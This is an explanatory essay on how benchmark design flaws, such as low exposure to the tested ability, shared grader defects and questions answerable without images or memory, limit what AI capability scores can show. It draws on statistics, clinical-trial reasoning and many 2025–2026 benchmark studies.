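# Can flaws in a benchmark leave it unable to say what a frontier AI model can do?

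## What must a test do to answer a question about a capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Companies, governments and the public base much of what they believe about frontier models (the most capable models of the day) on these scores. Developers publish them when they release a model, and the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks in several key provisions, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025).

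A test score is evidence about an ability only if the score depends on whether the model has that ability. Most people take a high score to mean that the model has the ability and a low score to mean that it doesn't, and they are often right. But a model can also fail because the test didn't let it use an ability it has, or pass without having the ability. Sometimes the score would have been the same whether or not the model had the ability. To identify such scores, we need a definition of capability and a rule for weighing evidence about one.

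### An example task

An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools instead of giving a single reply. In a fairly typical task, invented here as an example, the model receives a small software library and an instruction to repair its date-reading function, which fails on 29 February. The library's files, the command line and the installed packages make up the environment. The harness is the software that passes the model the instruction, runs its commands, returns their output, keeps the history and stops the run after, say, fifty commands. When the model stops, a grader marks the repair right or wrong, in this case using a script that runs tests the model has never seen. Three hundred such tasks, plus a rule that the score is the share of repairs marked right, would make a benchmark.

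A model that fails to fix a bug may be unable to find it. But it may also have failed because a package that the repair depends on wasn't installed, fifty commands were too few, or the hidden tests call the function by a name that isn't in the instruction. Carro and colleagues group the tools, settings, access route and budget under "operational context", and any of these can change the outcome even when the model stays the same. So can ambiguous wording, a one-off error in generation, or a script that misreads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

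### What it means to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

The scare quotes around "trying" are in the original, and the word means less here than it seems to. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which we can check by changing the input. Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34. If it is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. Now suppose we first tell the model to output 57 whatever the question. It will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it is repeating a number and its correct answer is not evidence that it was adding.

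The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picks words at random will answer any question correctly if given enough tries, but nobody would say it is able to answer the question.

The "if" clause separates competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what the system did on one occasion under particular conditions. Failing a task therefore does not prove that the system lacks the ability. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he keeps that ability when someone dims the lights, although he may start making mistakes. Similarly, adding a few solved examples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, or changing how the software samples the model's words can each raise a model's score without changing its internal parameters.

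To apply the definition, they propose running many test questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that were not attempts, and checking whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. A refusal to write malware, for example, would be discarded rather than counted as a failure. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin if few attempts remain.

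It also matters whether a claim is about the trained network alone or the network plus everything around it, because a benchmark always tests the combination. Harding and Sharadin use "the model" to mean the network alone and treat everything around it as conditions of the test. Adding a perfect content filter to a model would stop the combined product from producing hate speech, but the model itself would still have the ability.

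The account has a known problem. If safety training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the ability was gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. Philosophers have raised the same objection to conditional accounts of human ability since the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin propose requiring that some action leading to X be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a fair probability of producing it. They also doubt whether the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case. The problem matters little here because the model plainly attempts the repair in the date-repair task, and the concern is what hinders it.

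Machine-learning researchers sometimes use "capability" more loosely. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), it means getting at least one correct answer in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred therefore has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. On the conditional account, that model can't do the problem, since it nearly always fails. Which usage is better depends on the stakes. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, because even one success may be too many when the ability is harmful.

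An average pass rate doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability to do some tasks or has become less reliable at them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented model that gets four attempts at each of ten task instances. At first it solves nine of them on every attempt and never solves the tenth. In one kind of decline, it solves six on every attempt and never solves the other four, so it has lost the ability to do three tasks. In another, it still solves all nine on some attempts, but none on all four. The first decline gives a pass rate of 60%, and the second can too, if 24 of the 40 attempts succeed.

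### Construct validity

Test designers must turn even a good definition of a capability into tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can inspect directly. If Kevin is tested only on vases from the Yuan dynasty, his success is evidence that he can spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Exam questions have the same problem. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle, and a model's score is a poor guide to how well it calculates with larger ones.

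That last example comes from *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), the largest review of the subject by number of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445 articles, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and how its creators defended it.

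Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 21.1% of the articles, the benchmark required answers in a specific format, so a model may reason correctly and still be marked wrong for a formatting error.

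These figures count arguments for validity, not defects, so a benchmark may be sound even if its creators never defended it, or flawed even if they did. The coding was also somewhat rough. Most articles had one primary reviewer, and where two people read the same article, their agreement was moderate (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review may miss benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review, and it covers nothing from after 2024. It does establish that nobody can assume a benchmark is valid just because it was published at a good conference.

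### When a result counts as evidence

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that capability must be inferred from a benchmark score because the score does not measure it directly, and that this inference assumes some theory of how capability produces scores. One of the simplest theories they describe comes from educational testing and requires two probabilities for each question. The slip probability is the chance that someone who has the required skill gets the question wrong. The guess probability is the chance that someone without the skill gets it right.

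Those two numbers fix how much a result is worth. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, takes this form:

odds of capability after the result = odds before × P(result if capable) / P(result if not capable)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the capability, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A result therefore bears on a capability only if it is more or less probable with the capability than without it.

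On a good test, capable models might pass 90% of the time and incapable ones 10%. A capable model would then fail with a probability of 0.1 and an incapable one with a probability of 0.9. If the probability that a model has the ability starts at 50%, one failure lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%.

Now suppose the task is so hard, or so badly built, that capable models pass 5% of the time and incapable ones 2%. Both will probably fail (0.95 against 0.98), so one failure only lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 0.95 / 1.93, or about 49%. If the two pass rates are equal, the probability stays at 50% even after a million runs.

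| Pass rate if capable / if not | After one failure | After one pass | After ten independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 10% | 90% | under 0.001% |
| 5% / 2% | 49% | 71% | 42% |
| equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, a failure barely changes the probability, but a pass raises it to 71%, because capable models pass two and a half times as often as incapable ones. So a task can be informative when a model passes it even if a failure provides almost no evidence. Repeated failures help a little, but it takes 71 independent ones to lower the probability to the 10% that the good test reached with one.

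*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, applies the same arithmetic to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If a fixed list of harmful prompts draws a harmful reply from an unsafe model once in a thousand prompts and from a safe one half as often, it would take roughly 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply to provide as much evidence. An attack that works on 90% of both unsafe and safe models provides no evidence when it fails. These rates are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to capability tests generally. How often a capable model passes means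 little until one knows how often an incapable one does. Kaur also uses a theorem from information theory to show that rescoring or averaging the results cannot add evidence that the runs did not contain.

These rates are usually unknown for a real benchmark, but evaluators can estimate them with positive controls, which are runs by something known to have the ability, and negative controls, which are runs by something known to lack it. A rough estimate is often enough. For example, if the missing package would have made even a capable model fail the date-repair task, evaluators don't need a precise rate.

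### Assay sensitivity

Clinical trials can have the same problem, and medicine has long had a term for the property they need, assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines it as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". Loosely, a trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference that was there. The document is the American edition of a guideline that an international working group wrote for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States.

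The error that results from a lack of assay sensitivity depends on the trial's design. If the trial tries to show that a new drug beats a placebo, a good drug looks useless. If it tries to show that a new drug is no worse than an established one, a useless drug can look as good as the established one, because neither had an effect under the conditions of the trial. AI evaluations can make a similar mistake to the second one. Equal scores support the claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last only if the test would have given a more dangerous model a different score.

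According to the guideline, when a trial finds a difference between two treatments, the result itself shows that the trial could detect one. When a trial finds no difference, the evidence that it could have detected one must come from a record of similar trials that regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and from signs that the investigators ran this trial properly. The guideline lists depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies among the conditions for which drugs known to work cannot regularly beat a placebo, even in well-run trials.

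Benchmarks partly share this asymmetry. If one model scores 70% on a benchmark and another scores 20%, the benchmark has detected some difference between them. But a drug trial assigns patients at random, so the drug is the only systematic difference between the groups, whereas two AI models differ in many ways. The fifty-point gap might reflect skill at repairing software or skill at following a fussy output format. We can therefore conclude less from a gap in scores than from a difference between two arms of a trial, and construct validity remains an open question.

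### Noise and shared defects

It is tempting to think that more data will cure a weak test. Sometimes it will. In the oldest model of test scores, classical test theory, a score is a true value plus a random error that averages zero:

score = true score + error

Jo and Wilson observe that nearly all AI evaluations implicitly assume this statistical model when they report a plain average. If it holds, adding tasks makes the score more precise. An AI model with a true success rate of 40% will typically score within about 5 points of that on 100 tasks, and within about half a point on 10,000.

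Jo and Wilson think that a more realistic equation for AI has further terms:

score on an item = ability on that item + shift from phrasing + shift from settings + shift from context + random error

More data reduces some of these terms but not others. Running the same question again averages out only the random error. Adding new questions, or new phrasings of the old ones, also averages out the shifts from phrasing, if those shifts raise scores about as often as they lower them. Jo and Wilson have to assume this, and a benchmark with one hand-written phrasing per question gives no way to check it. A shift from the harness or the grader is the same on every task, so adding tasks doesn't reduce it. The drug-trial guideline reserves the word "bias" for systematic errors like this.

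Suppose a grader rejects a third of all correct answers because of how the model formats them. A model that solves 60% of the tasks will then score around 40%. Using 10,000 tasks brings the standard error down to about half a point, but the score will still be about 20 points too low.

Shared defects distort the calculations in the table above even more, because those calculations treat each failure as independent evidence. If the good test, with pass rates of 90% and 10%, also has a 20% chance of a broken set-up that fails every model, the probability of capability is 23% after one failure and 20% after two. It then rises, reaching 40% after twenty failures in a row and approaching 50% as the failures continue. Even an incapable model should pass about twice in twenty attempts by luck, so a long unbroken run of failures is mostly evidence that the test does not work.

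Averaging scores from many benchmarks gives a better estimate of a capability if the benchmarks' faults are unrelated, but often they aren't. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns's 2025 master's thesis at Oxford, argues that although individual benchmarks have contamination, mislabelled answers and other faults, many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should improve the estimate "simply by the law of large numbers". However, Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some items from earlier benchmarks, and errors can be copied along with them. Benchmark scores can also share an influence other than ability. When Kearns applied the standard psychological method for extracting underlying abilities to a large set of public scores, the dominant factor looked like a stand-in for model size, which was not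 quite the ability anyone wanted to measure. Instead of adding more scores, he used a better statistical model with size as a separate term.

### Three senses of "unanswerable"

When a test can't distinguish models that have a capability from models that lack it, people sometimes call the question about that capability "unanswerable", which can mean very different things.

Some questions about a capability may be impossible for any behavioural test to answer, even in principle. Harding and Sharadin give the possible example of whether a model has "genuine" understanding of language or is merely sensitive to which words occur together. If these two abilities would produce identical behaviour under every condition, the likelihood ratio of any behavioural result is exactly 1. Even then, they see some hope that researchers could look inside the model and study how it arrives at its outputs. Few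 questions about frontier models are of this kind, and whether a model can repair a date function is certainly not one of them.

A question may instead be beyond any test now available. Harding and Sharadin call some capabilities "benchmark-resistant", meaning that they do not suit a fixed test written in advance. Their examples include making a new scientific discovery, writing beautiful poetry and organising a particular person's calendar. An expert who works with the model for a week might still form a well-founded view. Rare behaviour is hard to test for a different reason. Kaur considers a test meant to distinguish between two possible rates of harm, one half the other, and requires only that a result with no harmful responses halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur calculates that no fixed list of up to 100,000 prompts can meet this modest requirement if the higher rate is below about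 1.4 in 100,000, but does not claim that any particular danger is that rare. The limit applies to passive lists of prompts, and a procedure that provokes the behaviour far more often in unsafe models than in safe ones avoids it. Questions that no current test can answer can become answerable when somebody invents a better method.

The mildest sense is that this test, as built, can't answer the question. The date-repair task is an example. Its missing package makes every model fail, capable or not, so the failures are no evidence about the capability. The same task may work once the package is installed. A flaw in one benchmark shows only that this benchmark can't answer the question. Showing that no available test can answer it requires examining the others.

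## Can a test environment never call for the ability it is meant to measure?

Yes, and it can happen even when nothing is broken. If a missing package makes every model fail the date-repair task, somebody will probably notice. But an environment that never calls for an ability can run smoothly for years and produce plausible scores, even though models do equally well with or without the ability.

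A test of planning might be a game in which a model walks through rooms collecting coins in a limited number of steps. A greedy player always goes for the nearest coin, while a planner works out the whole route first. If taking the nearest coin first is also the best route in every room, both players get the same score. Planning raises the score only when the most attractive next move is a mistake, for example because the nearest coin is behind a door that locks after the player enters, leaving ten other coins on the wrong side. If the game has no such situations, it may still be hard, since the model has to read the map and count its steps, but the scores can't show whether the model can plan.

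Long-term memory is a more practical example. An assistant that talks to someone for months has to keep facts from early conversations and bring them back when they matter. A test designer might put an entire long chat history into the prompt and ask about something from the first week. But if the history fits into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the model can read the answer in the prompt. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, defines context as the information currently exposed to a model, and memory as the mechanism that determines what survives and when it can come back. A model with no memory in this sense could get full marks on the test.

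In both examples, the ability changes the outcome in some situations but not in others. A discriminating task is one that puts the model in a situation where the ability changes the outcome. On any other task, the likelihood ratio is 1, whatever the result.

### How exposure limits the gap between scores

Call one run of a task an episode. Suppose that a share d of episodes reach a situation where the ability matters, and that there the ability raises the success rate from s to s + D. In all other episodes, models succeed at some rate r whether or not they have the ability. Then:

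score with the ability = (1 − d) × r + d × (s + D)

score without it = (1 − d) × r + d × s

expected gap = d × D

If 2% of the game's rooms have a locking door, and planning raises success in those rooms by 80 points, the expected gap between a model that can plan and one that can't is 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points. A benchmark of 300 episodes has little chance of detecting that gap, because near a score of 60%, the standard error of the difference between two models on 300 episodes each is 4 points.

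The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of episodes each model would need:

n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / (d × D)²

Here p is the score that both models are close to. The constant 7.85 reflects the usual settings of a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p = 0.6, the locking-door game needs about 14,700 episodes per model.

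| Share of episodes that need the ability (d) | Expected gap if D = 0.8 | Episodes needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 points | about 150 |
| 10% | 8 points | about 590 |
| 2% | 1.6 points | about 14,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.16 points | about 1.5 million |
| 0 | 0 | no number suffices |

Because the formula squares the gap, a situation that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many episodes. Giving both models the same episodes reduces the number needed, since easy and hard rooms then affect both alike. But if chance makes their results differ in a fifth of the rooms, detecting the 1.6-point gap still takes about 6,100 rooms.

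Finding out which episodes need the ability and scoring those separately is much more efficient. Among 500 rooms, about ten will have a locking door. If planners get through nine of the ten and greedy players get through one, the difference is clear. It is hard to see in the total score, which also counts the other 490 or so rooms.

The formula holds only if the ability makes no difference elsewhere. If planners used up their steps on needless detours in simple rooms, they would lose points there. With d at 2%, a small loss could cancel or reverse the gap.

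### Memory tests that need little memory

LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, comes close to the invented memory test. *PRISM* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the full history at about 26,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) per question. The largest context windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or even millions, so the whole conversation fits many times over. But a model can still miss facts in the text it is given. With GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, supplying the full history gave a score of 0.468 on questions that combine several facts, against 0.787 for PRISM, a retrieval system that picked out about 2,000 tokens. LoCoMo can therefore distinguish better and worse ways of finding facts in a long text, but it can't show how a system would cope with a history too long for its context window.

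It also contains few questions that require connecting pieces of evidence. By Peng and colleagues' count, 73.4% of the 1,540 questions they used rest on a single piece of evidence, and at most about 3%, or roughly 46 questions, need true bridging, where one fact leads to the next. If a better bridging method raised success on those questions by 50 points, the total score would rise by about 1.5 points. When one of their comparisons showed no effect, Peng and colleagues blamed "benchmark structure". With so few bridging questions, that is a reasonable explanation, although a method that doesn't work would have produced the same result. An independent audit reported wrong reference answers for 99 of the 1,540 questions, about twice as many as test bridging.

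*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, cites that audit and objects to the question format itself. From a question such as "What messaging platform does the team use?", the model can tell that a fact about platforms exists and is wanted. An assistant at work gets no such hint when someone tells it to post an update in the team's channel. It has to realise that it should look something up. A benchmark made only of direct questions never calls for that ability, so d is zero for it, even if d is high for recall.

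DolphinBench uses errands instead of questions. It has three invented office workers, each with 200 tasks and several years of simulated messages (about 500,000 tokens). In one task, the start-up boss Morgan mentions in a January session that she still gets Blue Bottle coffee if she is out early enough. Much later, the agent is told to order a small latte for pickup because she is out early. The instruction leaves out the café, and the agent passes only if it orders from Blue Bottle.

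Rathi and colleagues include a task only if an agent can solve it with perfect memory and can't solve it without. To check this, they ran every task four times with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The two runs that were given the original messages the task depends on both had to pass, and the two runs without those messages both had to fail. They also read the runs to confirm that the failures came from missing information rather than a faulty tool, and they revised or dropped tasks that didn't qualify. They compared 16 earlier memory benchmarks and credited one with part of this check and none with all of it.

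This is a good rule, but two failures are weak evidence that a task can't be solved without memory. If there were four cafés and an agent without the history picked one at random, it would fail both runs 56% of the time, and the task would be kept. A model with better judgment about cafés might also guess correctly where Luna did not. And Rathi and colleagues list histories longer than a context window as future work, so a model with a large enough window may be able to fit the whole history in it here too. The tasks would then require such a model to use old information, but not necessarily to store and retrieve it.

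The scores do vary with the memory system. With Luna in the same harness, five systems scored between 59.2% and 70.7%. With a weaker model, MiniMax M3, the range was 20.0% to 47.8%. The benchmark's makers work at Mem0, whose product came first in both groups. A rival, Honcho, beat it in a third group that used Claude Sonnet 5.

Running a test with and without the needed information also gives a rough estimate of d × D, even when d is unknown. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports six sets of scores on memory tests for a model given no context and for the same model given exactly the right context. The two scores differ by 38 to 76 points, so memory could matter a lot on these tests, but that doesn't show that they require a dedicated memory system. *AMA-Bench* (2026) compares such systems with simply keeping the long record in the model's context, across six families of agent tasks, and the simple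 method often scores best. Either the memory systems are poor or the tasks don't yet require what they offer, and the comparison alone can't show which.

Guo and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they reviewed 82 benchmarks and test protocols. They point out that a correct answer may come from the current context or from what the model learned in training. In VideoWebArena, for example, agents watch tutorial videos and then carry out tasks on websites, but what they saw can stay in context, so the scores don't isolate memory. None of the 23 video benchmarks in the survey directly tests conflicting memories, so an agent that can sort out contradictory records would have no occasion to do so there.

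Some benchmarks are designed to require the memory they test. DMV-Bench sends an agent through several online shopping sessions and plants visual details in the product pictures that no text description contains, so the agent must retain the pictures themselves. LIBERO-Mem has robot tasks in which the current camera view isn't enough to choose the right action, so the robot must remember where objects were earlier.

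### When a model can guess what it should have asked

A test environment may give models many chances to use an ability without requiring it. *DETOUR* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about asking good questions, contains 1,011 prompts in which someone tries to recall a name on the tip of their tongue. In one, the person remembers a film with an actor who once played a man with amnesia in an action thriller. The model under test can search the web and question a second model, the Memory Agent, which plays the person and sees a file with a further clue. Here the clue is a picture of an astronaut, and the answer is *The Martian*.

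To see whether the questions matter, Li and colleagues took the Memory Agent away. These are the results on the text-only prompts:

| Model | Average queries to the Memory Agent | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.46 | 66.9% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.86 | 59.0% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.73 | 45.6% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3 | 0.25 | 20.4% | 18.8% |

GPT-5's accuracy without anyone to ask is nearly half its accuracy with the Memory Agent. Li and colleagues found that when models could answer a prompt alone, the answer was often the most popular candidate. They had tried to prevent such prompts by giving the prompt writers a tool to check whether GPT-5 could already find the answer, and encouraging them to revise if it could. Encouragement is weaker than DolphinBench's requirement, and the 31.2% suggests it wasn't enough.

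GPT-5's 36-point drop suggests that asking helps, but the exact size of the drop doesn't mean much. Li and colleagues ran the test without the Memory Agent only once and used a different prompt for it, so the drop is probably inflated or deflated. In a separate experiment on 100 instances, GPT-5's score ranged from 45.5% to 59.6% when only the worked example in the prompt changed. That 14-point difference is too small to explain the whole drop.

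### Image questions answered without the image

The longest-documented examples of this problem are questions about pictures. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that early datasets contained many questions a model could answer from language alone. For example, a model can say that a banana is yellow without looking at the picture. In response, Goyal and colleagues rebalanced a popular dataset in 2017, and Agrawal and colleagues built test sets in 2018 in which the usual answers were no longer the likely ones. In 2024 Chen and colleagues found that a substantial share of the questions in popular benchmarks still didn't need the picture.

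Recent papers still find that models can answer many visual questions without the image. In *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which is supposed to need expert knowledge. *MMGist* attributes this to some questions whose wording or answer options leave only one plausible answer, and to others that ask for general knowledge that the picture doesn't add to. *DatBench* (2026) used 27 models to look for such questions and found that over 70% of the examples in its "General" group could be answered without the image.

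Some correct answers given without the image are lucky guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. If every question had four options and the five models picked at random, at least one would be right on 76% of them. The real questions were not all of that form, and one of the models mostly returned empty answers. Even so, counting the questions that at least one model got right is clearly a poor way to measure how many don't need the image.

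Ratios can mislead in the same way. Imagine a model that gets 30% on four-option questions with the image and 25% without it. It has kept 83% of its score, and yet it is purely guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) therefore subtracts the chance rate c before dividing:

retention without the image = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

For a small model with three billion parameters, the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse had similar values before the correction, at 0.83 and 0.85. After it, the values were 0.27 and 0.66. The model needed the image for most of its above-chance performance on BLINK, but not on MathVerse.

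*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models of late 2025 on six well-known benchmarks and found that, without any images, they kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. That figure isn't corrected for guessing, which accounts for part of it. The paper's other experiment provides stronger evidence. It trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out test questions, this model beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it had practised on the benchmark's style of question, its result doesn't prove that the frontier models ignored the X-rays. But since a model can beat radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray, a high score there is weak evidence of being able to read one.

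Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. In the second case, the model tended to describe an image that wasn't there and reason from that description. A benchmark designer who uses the first method to screen out questions that a model can answer without the image will underestimate how many there are.

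Test makers can write image questions that pass the check. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reran its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, on all 522 tasks with only the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three, as one would expect from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. One such question was whether a seated musician could touch the conductor. Without seeing the scene, the model answered no and said the conductor was too far away. The benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* also passes, at least for the six open models tested without images, which lost between 34 and 61 points on its basic questions.

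A benchmark that passes with today's models may not pass with a later one. How often a model needs to look at the picture depends partly on what else it knows, and a model that has read more about conductors, diagrams and chest X-rays needs to look less often. So d can fall as models improve, even if the test stays the same.

### Multi-step questions answered in one step

Questions that are supposed to need several steps of research, which researchers call hops, have a similar weakness. "In which city was the director of this film born?" seems to need two steps, finding the director and then the birthplace, but one search is enough if the article about the film mentions both. HotpotQA, from 2018, is still the most widely used benchmark of this type, according to *RASER* (2026). In 2022, Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by chaining single-hop questions together in a way meant to leave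 fewer shortcuts.

The ScienceON AI Challenge, a competition in South Korea, seems to have had almost no multi-step questions. *SHRAG* (2025) describes how the winning team submitted one set of results that treated the questions as multi-step and another that treated them as single-step. The scores did not differ significantly. A badly built multi-step method could have produced that result on its own, but human judges then confirmed that nearly every question could be answered from a single paper. The competition therefore gave systems almost no opportunity to show whether they could connect information across papers.

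One can check for this before running the test by reading the questions. The audit in *HopRefusalBench* (2026) counts a hop only if something in the question's wording would force a solver to take it. Being in the hidden path from which the designers generated the question isn't enough. The alternative is to look at results, as *RASER* does when it sorts questions by what improves the answers. Some questions are already answered correctly after one round of retrieval, some are answered wrongly whatever the method, and some gain little from extra steps. In the remaining group, an extra retrieval step clearly improves the answer. Only that group can distinguish a system that is good at multi-step retrieval from one that isn't, and its share of the questions estimates d for the methods tried.

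### When the model doesn't get that far

The evidence can also be missing when the environment does contain the right situation. Suppose the coin game has a locking door in room five, but a model misreads the map and runs out of steps in room three. The run shows nothing about how the model would have handled the door, so it would be wrong to count it as evidence that the model can't plan. It does show that the model is bad at reading this map, which may be worth knowing.

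*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checked, for 6,404 individual hops in MuSiQue, whether the passages a question-answering system had retrieved contained the fact it needed. They did 68.5% of the time at the first hop, but only 18.5% at the fourth. The system therefore seldom had the fourth fact to reason with, however well it could reason over four linked facts.

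*VehicleMemBench*, a benchmark of in-car assistants, shows how the confusion affects a ranking. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran models twice, once with memories the models had summarised themselves and once with the correct memory supplied. Gemini 3 Pro Preview completed 64.8% of the tasks with its own summaries and 90.6% with the correct memory, while GLM-4.7-Flash went from 24.2% to 55.4%. GLM failed nearly half the tasks even when given everything it needed to remember, because it couldn't operate the car's controls reliably, so those failures are weak evidence about its memory. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues divide the first score by the second, which gives 0.72 for Gemini and 0.44 for GLM. This still leaves a gap between the models, but a smaller one than the raw scores suggest.

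Qwen3 in DETOUR is a less clear-cut case. It queried the Memory Agent on only one in four prompts, though it could have done so on every one, so removing the agent hardly changed its score. This low query rate is evidence against the claim that Qwen3 can tell when to query, but there is very little evidence about how well it uses the answers, because it rarely received any.

In the formula, d is the share of episodes that offer the situation multiplied by the share of those in which the model reaches it. When the environment never offers the situation, a stronger model won't help, and someone has to write new tasks. When the environment offers it but the model doesn't reach it, evaluators can start the model at the door, or supply the first three facts and test the fourth hop. Counting only the runs that got there unaided can mislead, because those runs are likely to involve easier questions,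 and a weak model's few successes at the fourth hop can then look better than a strong model's many. If no model has reached the situation, a solution written by the task's author can show whether it is reachable.

### Does a test have to identify the mechanism?

The complaint about each test so far has been that models with and without an ability behave alike in it. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) makes the stronger demand that a benchmark should identify the mechanism behind the behaviour. The paper proposes an audit, called Epistematics, for use before a benchmark is built. The auditor writes down the capability as its proponents describe it, works out what theory of it they rely on, and derives what that theory requires of the system and its environment. The auditor then asks whether the proposed test could distinguish a system that meets those requirements from one that uses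 a simpler substitute. A benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism can pass it, or if it can't uniquely identify a system that has the mechanism.

Kalaitzidis lists five ways a benchmark can fail. Context blindness is the exposure problem under another name: a benchmark that never varies the context never creates the conditions in which general competence would differ from skill at one family of tasks. The closely related approximation ceiling occurs when the test stays inside the conditions for which engineers optimised the system, so nobody sees where the system breaks down. In proxy substitution, a system exploits statistical patterns in the stand-in task. In criterion leakage, it matches human performance on a measure such as speed of learning by brute force. Architectural indistinguishability occurs when a system's design rules out the mechanism behind the ability, but the test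 records only outcomes and so can't show that the mechanism is missing.

The worked example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that keep learning on their own after deployment, without engineers preparing their training. Their design has one system that learns by observing, one that learns by acting, and a third that switches between the two. They suggest two overall tests. The first compares how many trials the machine and people need to learn a new task. The second measures how many hours of speech the machine needs to reach a child's level of language.

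Kalaitzidis argues that these counts can't support the proposal's claims. Dupoux and his co-authors appeal to cybernetics, a research tradition from the 1940s and 1950s that treats learning as the correction of errors through live feedback from the environment. But a machine might need few trials because its earlier training had already covered something similar. To distinguish learning from feedback from the effects of earlier training, Kalaitzidis would disrupt the feedback during the test to see whether the machine adapts differently, and would include tasks that earlier training could not have prepared it for. Large sandbox video games might suit these tests because experimenters can alter their rules, although developers could eventually optimise for those games too.

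The false positives in the audit are predictions, because Kalaitzidis didn't build a machine that passes the two tests without learning. The audit also depends on how one reads the claim. Kalaitzidis derives strict requirements from cybernetics and several schools of psychology because the proposal cites them. Its authors could reply that they borrowed ideas from these fields without accepting whole theories.

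A more basic reply comes from functionalism, the view that whether a system has an ability depends on what it does, not how it does it. To a functionalist, if two machines would behave identically in every possible situation, either both can learn or neither can. Kalaitzidis anticipates this reply and objects that the traditions cited in the proposal explicitly rejected matching outputs as the standard of competence. The objection is fair against someone who claims a particular mechanism. If a company says its product learns through live feedback, for example, good results don't establish that it works that way. The objection is much less persuasive against someone who claims only that the product can learn new tasks.

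Most capability claims are of that second kind, and for them, how a system works matters only when it affects what the system can do. Harding and Sharadin propose defining a capability as reliable success if the system tries, with no reference to mechanism. On that definition, people and pocket calculators can both add, and a test of addition isn't defective just because it doesn't distinguish between them. The test would still fail Kalaitzidis's requirement that a test uniquely identify the mechanism.

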